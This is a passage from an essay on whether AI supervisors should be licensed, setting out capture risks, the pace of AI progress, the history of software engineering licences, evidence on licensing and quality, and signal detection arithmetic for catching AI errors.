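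North Carolina's dental board took this so far that the dispute reached the US Supreme Court, in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. The other two were a dental hygienist and a consumer whom the governor appointed. Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and eight of the ten people who served on the board in the relevant years earned substantial fees from whitening. By 2003 people who were not dentists were offering the service for less. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers.

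Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters telling these competitors and their suppliers to stop. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence is a crime, though state law did not specify that whitening teeth was dentistry. The board also suggested that shopping malls evict the whitening kiosks, and the competitors gave up. The board never adopted a formal rule, which an independent state commission would have reviewed.

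The Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the board under competition law, and the board replied that it was immune as a state agency. The US Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The Court described a "structural risk" that people in the dentists' position will confuse their own interests with the state's goals, but it did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

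The ruling does not forbid boards of practitioners, and it did not change the dentists' licensing examination. It would also do little to restrain a federal board like the one Sharma proposes for AI engineers, because American competition law generally does not apply to federal agencies.

Any board for AI supervisors would have trouble finding independent experts, since a few companies employ most of the people who have run a leading chatbot or a fleet of driverless cars. If Waymo and Tesla both had seats on a board for remote assistants, Waymo could propose that no assistant may steer a car, and Tesla could propose that every assistant must prove able to drive one remotely. Both proposals have respectable safety arguments, but each would force the other company to rebuild its operation. The two companies might still agree that candidates must train on a simulator made from millions of miles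 of recorded driving, which a start-up does not have.

AI companies would want something somewhat different from what the dentists wanted. Dentists gain when there are few of them because they sell their own work, whereas an AI company pays its supervisors' wages and would rather have plenty of them. It would probably favour an easy examination combined with fixed costs that a large training department can absorb.

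Licence holders can also gain influence over the rules after licences are issued. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, recalls that broadcasters' licences once carried expectations of fairness and a diversity of voices, and that the industry got these weakened or removed. Wheeler was arguing against licences for AI companies, and the comparison fits individual supervisors less well. Radio licences have to be limited because stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, but any number of people can pass an examination.

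The best reply to the capture objection is that a company can already write its own rules. Waymo, for example, sets and marks the test for its own agents and decides who passes. Even on a board full of industry people, rivals would have to agree on the rules and publish them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets a plant write its operators' examination but must approve it, which suggests that industry experts can do the drafting if someone else has final approval.

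A reasonable mix of organisations is building Britain's AI assurance profession, but the one designing it may well end up selling its certificates. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, BCS, the computing body, leads the work on professionalization. TechUK, a trade association, leads the industry advisory group, and two public bodies, the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute, are central to the work on measurement.

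### Fewer people on shift

Every entry requirement, whether a fee, a degree or months of unpaid study, deters some people. With fewer candidates, employers must pay more or hire fewer people. Economists have measured these effects in many licensed occupations, but in AI supervision a shortage of staff can also be dangerous. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars. If licensed agents cost 50% more, the company could afford about 47 on its present budget, or one for every 64 cars. They might be better agents, but the cars would wait longer for their answers.

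Small organisations would find a certification requirement harder to meet. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs, or about five once holidays and sickness are included. A rule like the one for North American power grids, which requires a certified person at every real-time post, would oblige a hospital to find about five certified people for each post. A small hospital might instead switch the AI tool off at night, or rename the post so that the rule no longer applied.

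A degree requirement would do the most damage, since hardly anyone has a degree in supervising AI. A former bus driver might be very good at reading a street scene on a screen but could not meet Germany's requirements for technical supervisors. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), firms in AI assurance already report trouble finding people with the full range of skills.

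However, much of this scarcity comes from requirements that a licensing scheme does not need. If an exam closely resembles the job and anyone can take it for a modest fee, it mainly excludes people who would do the job badly. A recognised qualification may even attract people. The UK government expects official backing to reassure newcomers that a course leads to a real career, though it has no results yet to confirm this.

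### A syllabus for last year's systems

Examiners work slowly because they take care to match the examination to the job. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the examinations for American engineers, generally revises the content of its civil engineering exams every five to seven years, according to ENR's *Civil Engineer License Exam Update Focuses on Specializations*. A panel of experts and a testing specialist survey practitioners about which topics matter. Another committee turns the answers into an outline, and a team then writes the questions. Candidates can trust the resulting examination to reflect the job, but only as people did it when they answered the survey. Colleges then teach what the examination covers, and an employee who follows the approved method is safer from blame than one who tries a better method.

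AI systems change much faster than that. The research group METR measures their progress with a "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on a set of largely software tasks.

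If a credential lasts T months and the horizon doubles every d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) before the credential expires. For a three-year credential and a doubling time of 3.6 months, that factor is 1,024. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. With the seven months that METR reported in early 2025, the factor is about 35.

| Life of the credential | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
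|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3 times |
| 3 years | 1,024 times | 35 times |
| 6 years | about 1 million times | about 1,250 times |

The best public models now reach about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Ten more doublings would take them to roughly 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. That is an extrapolation, and the trend could slow down or speed up long before then. Still, anyone who writes a syllabus today around what models cannot do will probably have to discard much of it before the first certificates expire.

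The figure of 1,000 measures what models can do, however, and a supervisor's knowledge need not go out of date as quickly. Knowledge of one model's quirks or one dashboard's layout does expire quickly. But a stopped school bus looks the same to a remote assistant whichever version of the driving software is in use. A safety officer who understands why a handful of missed bleeds might be chance, and why 50 probably are not, can apply that knowledge to next year's tool. The habit of asking what else could explain a reassuring instrument reading would have helped at Three Mile Island in 1979, and it is still useful.

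METR's measure also follows the newest models, while many supervisors work with older ones. A clinic, for example, may keep the same scan-reading tool for years. Progress is also uneven across tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a vague user complaint points to a real fault is arguably closer to that kind of work than to coding.

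Critics of a fixed syllabus still have a good argument, because the job is changing. As models take on longer tasks, a supervisor can no longer check the result by redoing the work, and has to judge it from tests, samples and other models' reviews. Software may also take over parts of the job, as happened when a newer Claude model found a bug in Anthropic's coding assistant. The skills that stay useful longest may be too general to examine well.

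### What happened to the software engineer's licence

Software engineers had this argument a generation ago. The security specialist Bruce Schneier saw the appeal of Sharma's proposal in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) but wrote that licensing "never seemed feasible".

American states license engineers under the title of Professional Engineer. A candidate usually needs an accredited degree, four years of experience and passes in two examinations, one on engineering fundamentals and one on professional practice. In June 1998 Texas became the first state to offer the licence in software engineering, and its licensing board asked the two main computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help set the standard. In May 1999 the ACM decided that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. In June 2000, after two task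 forces had reported, it withdrew from its joint work with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the work had become too closely tied to promoting the licence.

One of the task forces, led by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, studied software that can kill people when it fails. It consulted the licensing bodies, safety regulators and supporters of licensing, and unanimously advised against the licence. Knight and Leveson (2002), in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, explain that the fundamentals examination would have tested programmers on fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Many competent programmers had no computing degree. The examiners typically took three years to update an exam. Most states issued licences for life, so a person who graduated in 1970 and had learned nothing since would still count as qualified.

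Knight and Leveson also doubted that the examination could test the right thing. Legal challenges from candidates had driven the examiners to use only multiple-choice questions, which need one provably correct answer, and judgement about dangerous software rarely fits that format. There was also no agreed body of knowledge to examine, because the committee compiling one for software engineering had deliberately left out the special knowledge that safety-critical systems need. The most serious problem was that nearly everyone who wrote such software worked for a company or the government, and state laws generally exempted those employees from licensing. Knight and Leveson preferred a mixture of better education, technical standards, pressure from insurers and independent inspection of the software.

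Texas went ahead with licensing software engineers anyway. Ken Kennedy and Moshe Vardi, who taught computing at Rice University in Houston, had feared that universities would seek accreditation for their students' sake and lose control of their courses to outsiders who preferred standardization. Four years later, in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (2002), they reported that the licence had had "practically no effect" and that no student had asked them about it, though Rice did rename its software engineering course "software construction".

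Supporters of the software engineering licence eventually got a dedicated exam. When NCEES approved the plan, it announced that ten state licensing boards had written in favour. The first candidates sat the exam in 2013, but only 81 people took it in the first five sittings. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, against 317 for chemical engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two sittings in a row, and it withdrew this one after April 2019. Collins, an engineering professor on IEEE-USA's licensing committee, partly blames the fundamentals exam, for which many competent software engineers had the wrong background.

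Few software engineers needed the licence to work, so its failure does not show that they rejected licensing. The director of examinations at NCEES remarked that it is tough to attract candidates when state boards are not regulating the profession. We can therefore learn little from the failure about what a compulsory licence would do. It is a bigger problem for supporters of a voluntary certificate, who need employers to ask for it.

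Employers in the Canadian province of Alberta opposed a law that reserved the title "engineer" for people registered with the professional regulator, APEGA. More than 30 technology leaders complained to the premier in 2022 that the restriction discouraged workers from moving to the province, according to BetaKit's *Government of Alberta proposes changes to clear path for tech firms*. In November 2023 the government introduced a bill to let anyone use the title "software engineer", and a court refused to stop two companies from using it.

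Writing as APEGA's chief executive in *Notification of Changes to the Engineering and Geoscience Professions Act*, Nagendran said that the government had acted after lobbying by the technology industry and had turned down a compromise under which unlicensed staff would add "non-registered" to the title. People who practise engineering in the industry still need a licence, and APEGA (2024) later stressed that the exemption covers only that title. Even so, the episode complicates the theory of capture, because employers prevailed over practitioners who had a board and a century of tradition.

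### Running a system instead of building one

The history applies best to the engineer on call for a chatbot, who is usually a software engineer. That engineer may edit instructions and restore an old model on the same day, and examiners would have as much trouble defining the limits of the job as Knight and Leveson had with programming. Knight and Leveson's complaint that there was no agreed body of knowledge applies to all AI supervisors, whose occupation is younger than software engineering was in 2002.

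Other parts of the argument are weaker for people who supervise a system. Thousands of people in many places may contribute to a program, and it is hard to decide which of them need a licence. But a supervisor works in a specific post during scheduled hours, so regulators can require a licence for the post and check the shift records. Tying the licence to the post also removes the old exemption for company employees.

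Examiners can also watch a supervisor work in a simulator, which is harder to do with someone who spends a year designing a program. For a remote assistant, many scenes have a right answer that examiners could defend in court if a failed candidate sued. For example, a car must stop for a school bus with flashing lights. A hospital safety officer is harder to mark, because two sensible officers could look at the same slightly worrying dashboard and disagree about whether to raise the alarm that week or wait for more data.

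### Designing a better credential

Supporters of credentials usually answer the fear of capture by putting members of the public on the board. North Carolina's dental board had a consumer member, but neither that member nor the hygienist took part in the inquiry into teeth whitening. The US Supreme Court's ruling in the case suggests a stronger safeguard. It counts supervision as active only if someone from outside the market actually reviews the substance of a board's decision and has the power to veto or change it. A board for AI supervisors could let companies draft the examination and have a public official approve it, provided that the official had technical staff who could judge the draft without relying on the companies.

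The bodies that issue certificates need rules too. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a British government blog post, advises against accreditation requirements so demanding that they exclude start-ups, which may have better methods than established firms.

Performance tests are the best answer to scarcity. If candidates can show in a simulator that they notice faults and respond correctly, the examiner does not need to know where they studied. But a good simulator is expensive, and the large companies have the recordings needed to build one. Unless the law makes them share those recordings with the examiner on fair terms, these tests could increase the risk of capture.

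Shorter renewal cycles have limited benefit because no practical interval keeps up with the systems. At METR's latest rate, models' time horizons would grow tenfold during a one-year certificate and threefold during a six-month one. Frequent testing also costs more and takes supervisors off shift. It makes more sense to give short tests after major updates and to retest lasting knowledge at longer intervals, such as the three years used for grid operators.

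Modular certificates, which Groves and colleagues recommend for AI assurance, would put that division into practice. A supervisor would pass a general exam and then a module on driverless cars or medical imaging. When the technology changed, only the module would lapse. But a body that charges for each module may keep finding reasons to add more. A limit on the total fee would reduce that risk.

Legislators can also make the whole scheme expire after, say, five years unless they vote to renew it. Many American states began regular reviews of their licensing boards in the 1970s and 1980s, but the boards usually survived. The economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons counted only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. When legislators decide whether to renew the scheme, they need evidence that comes from outside the board.

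NiFhaolain and colleagues suggest requiring their licensed AI architect only on government contracts at first, and comparing harms in projects with and without one. A regulator could test supervisors in a similar way, by planting the same errors for licensed staff on public contracts and unlicensed staff elsewhere to catch. It would have to allow for differences in pay and experience between the two groups. If the licensed staff caught no more of the errors, the licence would lapse on the date already written into the law.

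## Does licensing raise the quality of work?

Hardly any AI supervisors need a licence yet, so nobody can compare licensed supervisors with unlicensed ones. Economists have made that comparison for many other occupations, and medical researchers have checked whether patients are less likely to die when their doctors did well in examinations. The results vary widely: licensing midwives in the early twentieth century very probably saved lives, while stricter licences for people who repair homes seem to have raised prices with little other effect. Whether AI supervision would be more like midwifery or home repair depends on what a licence requires and on what the researchers were able to measure.

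### Comparing states instead of people

Comparing people who hold a credential with people who don't is a misleading test of whether the credential improves their work, because the two groups may have differed to begin with. Suppose Waymo offered its remote agents a voluntary certificate and the most careful agents signed up. The certified agents would make fewer mistakes even if earning the certificate had taught them nothing. Economists call this problem selection, and it affects comparisons of pay as well as performance. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) found that American workers with a licence earn about 16% more per hour than similar workers without one, but some of them might have earned more anyway.

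Researchers can compare American states because they license different occupations. Texas licenses the opticians who supply glasses, for example, and Louisiana does not. A state's law applies to careful and careless opticians alike, so the comparison is less affected by which of them would have chosen to get a credential. Texas and Louisiana differ in other ways too, so researchers subtract the difference between the two states in occupations that both treat alike.

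Another approach is to follow states over time. If deaths fall by 10% in states that pass a law and by 3% in other states over the same years, researchers credit the law with the 7-point difference. That estimate will be wrong if something else that affects deaths changed at the same time in the states that passed the law.

Quality is harder to observe than pay. Governments record the number of opticians and their wages, but not the quality of the glasses they supply. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, such as customers' ratings, the price customers are willing to pay or the university a teacher attended. Deaths are a better measure, but in most occupations they are too rare to use.

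A licence also combines three things that can have different effects. It restricts entry, because people must spend time and money before they can start work. It usually requires some training. And it often includes a test, which screens out people who know too little.

These effects can work against each other. Angrist and Guryan (2003), in *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?*, explain how with a simple model. Let w be a teacher's wage, w_i the wage that applicant i could earn elsewhere, p_i the applicant's chance of passing the test, and c the cost of preparing for it and taking it. An applicant who is indifferent to risk will apply only if

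p_i × (w − w_i) ≥ c

The left side is what the applicant can expect to gain by applying. People with good alternatives gain little from teaching, so an expensive test can deter them even if they are certain to pass.

For example, suppose that teaching pays $30 an hour, that applicants' other options are spread evenly between $20 and $30, and that those options are a fair guide to ability. The average is $25. If applicants must then take a test that only those above $22 pass, and it costs them the equivalent of $2 an hour, the people who still become teachers have options worth between $22 and $28. The average is still $25, because the test has removed equal numbers of the weakest and strongest candidates. If the test cost the equivalent of $4 an hour, the average would fall to $24.

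### The effect of restricting entry

Kleiner and Soltas used a monthly US government survey that has asked about licences since 2015, with about 1.9 million responses in their main sample. They compared roughly 20,000 combinations of state and occupation, excluding occupations that every state licenses. They estimate that licensing everyone in an occupation raises wages by 15% and weekly hours by 3%, and reduces the number of people doing the job by 29%. The last figure is the least certain. Other versions of the calculation gave falls of about 8% to 32%, and the smallest of these could have been due to chance.

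The people who stayed away were mostly those who change occupations often. Employment fell by about half among the demographic groups that switch most, and hardly changed in the more settled half of the workforce. A licence is worth the effort only to someone who expects to use it for years. Remote assistance for driverless cars may well attract people who plan to stay for only a year or two, and they would be the first to look for other work if the job required a licence.

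Kleiner and Soltas inferred quality from customers' behaviour. If the price of a service rises and people keep buying nearly as much of it, they probably think it has improved. By this measure, customers valued licensed work more highly, but only enough to offset about 80% of the price increase. Higher wages offset about 60% of what the extra training cost workers. Overall, licensing reduced the combined value that workers and customers got from an occupation by about 12%, with a margin of error from about 1% to 22%.

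These figures apply to occupations that only some states license. The benefits may be larger in occupations such as medicine, which every state licenses. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing those occupations raises what customers are willing to pay by about 50%, more than enough to justify it. But this is an extrapolation, because no state has unlicensed doctors for comparison.

Customer reviews of home repairs measure quality more directly. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2019) studied more than a million customer requests posted over eight months in 2015 on a website for hiring people such as painters and interior designers. They scored how strict each state's rules were for each trade, based on requirements such as education and training. Where the rules were stricter by one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely values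 are spread), customers received 2.4% fewer quotes and paid 2.5% more, or about 17% more on jobs likely to cost over $1,000. They were no more likely to leave a five-star review, and slightly less likely to use the site again.

The website also showed customers when it had verified a professional's licence, usually a few days after they submitted proof. Customers were no more likely to hire a professional once the verified licence appeared, but they were more likely to hire one who had just received a first review. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions in the published version of the study.

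Reviews are a limited measure of safety because a customer may not discover for years that a roofer ignored basic precautions. Farronato and colleagues also acknowledge that their data may be too sparse to detect very rare but serious mistakes. About 140,000 of the requests led to a hire. If one in 10,000 of those jobs ended in serious harm, there would have been about 14 cases. A licence that prevented a quarter of them would have reduced the total by three or four, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

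Restricting entry can also harm customers who go without a licensed worker, and a study of licensed workers would miss that harm. In 1981 the economists Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston found that American states with stricter rules for electricians had fewer electricians, and that states with fewer electricians had more deaths from electrocution, probably because more people did their own wiring. The study compared different states at one point in time, so something else about those states might explain the deaths. Still, AI supervision carries a similar risk, because a clinic that cannot find a licensed supervisor might leave its scan-reading tool running with nobody watching for drift.

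Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao found in 2011 that tighter state regulations reduced the number of child care centres but raised the quality of care in those that remained. Whether children were better off overall depends on what happened to those who lost a place.

### The effect of training

The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from American midwives. At the start of the twentieth century, most women gave birth at home with a doctor or a midwife in charge, so a mother's survival depended heavily on one person's work. Few states regulated midwives. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen towns and cities began to require a licence.

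*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compares the dates and details of midwife licensing laws with official death records. For 18 states, the records covered years both before and after the law changed. Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War, so this would mean about 18% fewer deaths among their patients, provided that the law did not change how many women used a midwife.

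Hygiene was improving everywhere in these years, and states that licensed midwives might have been ahead. To check, Anderson and colleagues looked at deaths that better hygiene would also have prevented but that had nothing to do with midwives, such as those from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth. Those other deaths did not fall when a state began licensing midwives. Deaths in childbirth also had not begun to fall faster in those states before the law.

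The laws' requirements varied widely. In eight of the 18 states, a midwife could get a licence after some basic instruction from a public health nurse or a county health officer. Even there, deaths in childbirth fell by about 5%, about the same as in the five states that required an examination. They fell by around 13% in the five that required midwives to graduate from a recognised school, but the differences between the three groups could be due to chance.

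This is the closest any of these studies comes to isolating the effect of training. Restricted entry probably does not explain the benefit, because the number of women who told the census they were midwives did not fall after licensing and may have risen slightly. But the census largely missed women who occasionally delivered a neighbour's baby, and some of the benefit may have come from stopping them. Mississippi, one of the eight states with the lightest requirements, also judged applicants on character and cleanliness, which would have kept out some dangerous midwives regardless of what training the others received.

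The lessons were short and practical. Midwives learned to keep their hands and equipment clean, to recognise signs of danger, and to call a doctor when they saw one. An official in South Carolina wrote in 1920 that the instruction was mainly about "what not to do". These lessons are much closer to the work of supervising an AI system than an engineering degree is, because a remote assistant also needs to recognise a dangerous scene, avoid making it worse, and know when to pass it to someone more senior.

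Midwives could not easily learn these things from experience. About 650 mothers died for every 100,000 births. A licensed midwife in the South typically attended four or five births a year, so she would see a death less than once every 30 years. Even a busy midwife in a northern city, with 50 births a year, would see one only about every three years. She could work with unwashed hands for a long time without connecting them to the deaths. Somebody had to gather the evidence from thousands of births and pass on the conclusion. Roe's proposed academy would do the same for control rooms.

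Enforcement seems to have mattered too. Deaths fell by about 9% in urban areas, where officials checked licences more strictly, but by less than 4% in rural areas, where the fall could have been due to chance.

Making an existing licence stricter usually improves quality much less than introducing one. Anderson and colleagues point to several studies that found little or no effect on patients' health. In one, US Air Force recruits who grew up in states with the toughest rules for dentists had no better dental health than other recruits, though patients in those states paid more for basic treatment. The first training requirement may well bring most of the benefit, with each further requirement mainly adding to the cost.

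AI supervision has almost no licensing rules, so in law it resembles midwifery in 1900. In practice, how much licensing would help depends on the employer. Waymo already trains and tests its agents, so they might learn little by qualifying for a licence. A hospital that has given its clinical safety officer a dashboard but no training has much more to gain.

### The effect of testing

School teachers are a good group for studying the effect of tests because American states added tests to an existing licence. By 1999, 43 states required new teachers to pass a standardised test. Angrist and Guryan used government surveys of schools between 1987 and 2000, with nearly 5,000 school districts in each round, to compare districts with and without a testing requirement. Testing raised teachers' pay by 3% to 5%, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Teacher Certification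 Raises Salaries but not Quality* (2003). But new teachers in districts with testing had not attended more selective colleges, and they were no more likely to be teaching a subject they had studied.

As the $2 test example showed, average quality can stay the same while the weakest candidates disappear. Larsen, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution*, therefore looked at the bottom and top of the range as well as the middle. They combined records of 37 kinds of state requirement from 1991 to 2007 with a survey of 26,280 teachers. When a state's rules became stricter by one standard deviation, the quality of secondary school teachers at the bottom tenth of the range rose by 0.14 standard deviations. If quality follows a bell curve, that is roughly the difference between the 10th and the 13th percentile. The average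 and the top tenth did not change measurably, and there was no detectable effect on elementary school teachers.

The improvement came from requirements to take academic courses in subjects such as mathematics and English. Requirements to pass a test had no consistent effect.

The study can't show that courses work better than tests, because both teams measured a teacher's quality by the average entrance exam score at the college the teacher had attended. This measure indicates who became a teacher, but not what they learned on the required courses or how well they taught. The coursework rules may have worked only as a barrier that students from less selective colleges were less likely to get over. Similarly, a degree requirement for AI supervisors could raise the academic record of the people on shift without making any of them better at spotting a fault.

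Medicine offers a way to check whether a test measures anything useful. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared newly trained US hospital doctors' scores on the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certification exam with their patients' outcomes. The exam is separate from the licence to practise, though many hospitals expect doctors to pass it. According to ABIM, the study covered 6,898 doctors and 455,120 hospital stays by Medicare patients between 2017 and 2019. Patients whose doctor had scored in the top quarter were 8% less likely to die within seven days of admission, and 9% less likely to return to hospital within a week of going home, than patients whose doctor had scored in the bottom quarter.

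The study found no such link for the ratings that doctors had received from their own training programmes. This casts doubt on the idea that employers can judge competence just by watching people work. The teachers had seen these doctors treat patients for years, yet their ratings still predicted less than an exam did. One possible reason is that training programmes are reluctant to give their own trainees poor marks, and a company would be just as reluctant when rating its own AI supervisors.

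The result shows that scores on a written exam can be related to whether patients survive, which many people doubt. It does not show that the exam made anyone a better doctor, since high scorers might have been just as good if nobody had tested them. It also does not show that ABIM has put the pass mark in the right place, because the study compares high scores with low ones instead of passes with failures. ABIM charges for the exam and employs several of the researchers, so independent confirmation would be welcome.

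ABIM now lets doctors answer a steady stream of questions over several years instead of sitting one long exam every ten years. ABIM (2025) reports on a study of more than 4,000 hospital doctors who took part in 2022 and 2023, and of over 260,000 hospital stays by patients aged 66 and older. Again, patients of the higher scorers were less likely to die within a week of admission or to be readmitted within a week of discharge. This link is encouraging because frequent short tests suit a changing job better than a single long one does.

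The six main studies differ in how far they separate the effects of entry, training and testing.

| Study | What the researchers compared | How they measured quality | Effect the study isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleiner and Soltas | Occupations that some states license and others don't | What customers were willing to pay | None; it measures all three together |
| Farronato and colleagues | Strict and lenient rules for home services | Reviews and repeat use of the website | None; it measures all three together |
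| Anderson and colleagues | States before and after they first licensed midwives | Deaths in childbirth | Mostly training |
| Angrist and Guryan | School districts with and without a required test | Teachers' colleges and subjects | Testing, as a barrier to entry |
| Larsen and colleagues | Changes in states' rules for teachers | Teachers' colleges | Coursework and testing, as barriers to entry |
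| Gray and colleagues | Doctors with high and low exam scores | Deaths and readmissions | None; it shows whether scores predict results |

### Control rooms and computer certificates

There is little direct evidence from the occupations most like AI supervision. Researchers can't compare states with and without licensing for reactor operators, as they can for opticians, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses all reactor operators. The certification standard for grid operators became compulsory at the same time as dozens of other standards, so any later improvement could have come from one of those. Meltdowns and continental blackouts are also too rare for researchers to compare their frequency before and after a change in the law.

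Air traffic control came close to an experiment in August 1981, when President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking controllers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept planes flying with supervisors, military staff and the controllers who had stayed at work, but it also cut the number of flights. That made the job easier, so accident figures from those months are weak evidence of the value of a fully certified workforce. FAA researchers later gave working controllers a new aptitude test and found that higher scorers tended to be better at the job. As with the doctors, this suggests that a test can measure relevant ability, but it does not show what happens when a law requires one.

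Selection bias is worst for certificates in computing and cybersecurity because they are voluntary. An engineer who spends evenings studying for a certificate is probably more motivated than a colleague who doesn't. Much of the research is about whether certificates help people get hired or earn more, which depends on employers' beliefs as well as the holders' abilities.

A company could get a better answer fairly cheaply by offering to pay for a certificate for half of its on-call engineers, chosen by lottery, and then measuring how long each group took to find faults that testers had planted in a copy of the system. Because the lottery would decide who received the offer, motivation would not differ between the groups. The experiment would measure the effect of training and testing, but it could not measure how making the certificate compulsory would affect the supply of engineers.

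### What would carry over to AI supervisors

The disappointing results come mostly from work in which customers judge the outcome. Neither star ratings nor higher prices reflect harm to anyone but the customer. Kleiner and Soltas assume in their main calculation that no such harm occurs, but they note that this may be wrong in construction, where a badly built wall can fall on a passer-by. If a remote assistant gives a driverless car a wrong answer about a school bus, the passenger may notice nothing and give the ride five stars. The lack of a measured benefit in home repairs is therefore weak evidence against licensing people whose mistakes harm strangers.

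The midwife study could detect a benefit because deaths in childbirth were common enough to count and there were decades of records. Serious failures of AI supervision are probably much rarer for each decision a supervisor makes. A licence for remote assistants might prevent a quarter of all serious accidents, yet for years the statistics would look the same as if it were useless. Anyone who introduces such a licence will have to judge it, at least at first, by how well supervisors handle simulated or planted errors.

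Another difference is that a company can test the AI supervisors it hires, while a woman choosing a midwife in 1910 could not test the midwife. A licence should therefore be less useful to the company as a source of information. Teachers are the closest match to AI supervisors, since a school district hires them and children bear the consequences. State tests for teachers raised pay without bringing in teachers from better colleges.

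But an employer also has to know how to judge its staff, and the ratings from doctors' training programmes suggest that watching someone work for a long time is not enough. This supports requiring a test that someone other than the employer sets and marks. It gives less support to long compulsory courses or degrees, which do more to reduce the number of applicants.

The hardest condition for AI supervision to meet is that the field's knowledge changes slowly. By 1900 doctors had known for decades that clean hands prevent infection, but many of the people who delivered babies had not learned this. Licensing was a good way to spread the knowledge, and a midwife who learned the rules of hygiene in 1915 could safely follow them in 1940. AI supervision has fewer settled rules of this kind, so a licence could require supervisors to learn methods that do not work.

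A hospital could teach its safety officers to check a tool's recent record against an independent reading of a sample of scans, and a company could teach its remote assistants to answer "I can't tell" when the picture is poor. Both lessons take an afternoon and should remain useful through several versions of the software. If lessons this short prevent harm, as the midwives' lessons did, a brief course with a practical test might provide most of the benefit at a small fraction of the cost of a profession that takes years to enter.

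## Can training make people better at supervising AI?

A credential for AI supervisors is of little use if nobody can teach the skill it certifies. Learning to notice the rare mistakes of a machine that is usually right is hard, partly because its good record gives people a reason to stop checking. In experiments, people who practised with a failing system got much better at catching the kind of failure they had practised on. There is less evidence that warnings and general courses help, and no form of training has eliminated the problem.

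### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists analyse this kind of work with signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar. A supervisor looks at each output and either flags it or lets it through. Flagging a faulty output is a hit, letting one through is a miss, and flagging a good output is a false alarm. Two numbers describe how well a supervisor does. The hit rate H is the share of faulty outputs they flag, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of good outputs they flag.

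The value of a flag also depends on how often the system goes wrong. If p is the share of outputs that are faulty, the share of flags that point to a real error is

pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Suppose one output in 1,000 is wrong, and a supervisor catches 80% of the errors but also flags 5% of the good outputs. In 100,000 outputs, the supervisor catches 80 of the 100 errors and raises 4,995 false alarms, so only about 1.6% of the flags are real errors. If training raises the catch rate to 90% and lowers the false alarm rate to 2%, that share rises to about 4.3%.

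A supervisor can also catch more errors by becoming more suspicious, so signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone tells good outputs from bad, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they flag something. Under the theory's usual assumptions (bell curves of equal width for good and bad outputs), the first supervisor could reach a 90% hit rate with no gain in sensitivity by flagging about 11% of good outputs. In the table, each flag is assumed to take three minutes to check.

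| Supervisor | Errors caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Flags that are real errors | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% | 254 |
| After training | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% | 104 |
| Untrained but more suspicious | 90 | about 11,400 | 0.8% | about 570 |

Training saves work mostly by lowering the false-alarm rate. Even after training, though, 22 of every 23 flags are false, and colleagues who follow up on flags may stop taking them seriously.

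The trained supervisor and the suspicious one would get the same mark on an exam that counted only errors caught, so the exam also needs a limit on false alarms. The organisation spends more than three hours on checking for each error the untrained supervisor catches, and about 70 minutes for each one the trained supervisor catches. The right limit depends on the job, because three hours of checking is worthwhile to catch a missed brain bleed but not a clumsy sentence from a chatbot.

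Examiners also have to be careful about how many errors they put in a test. If half the outputs are wrong, 94% of the untrained supervisor's flags are correct. With the same skill, only 1.6% of that person's flags would be correct at work, where errors are much rarer.

### Practising with a machine that fails

Some of the best evidence on training comes from a laboratory in Berlin, where engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading appeared only when they clicked on it and vanished after ten seconds.

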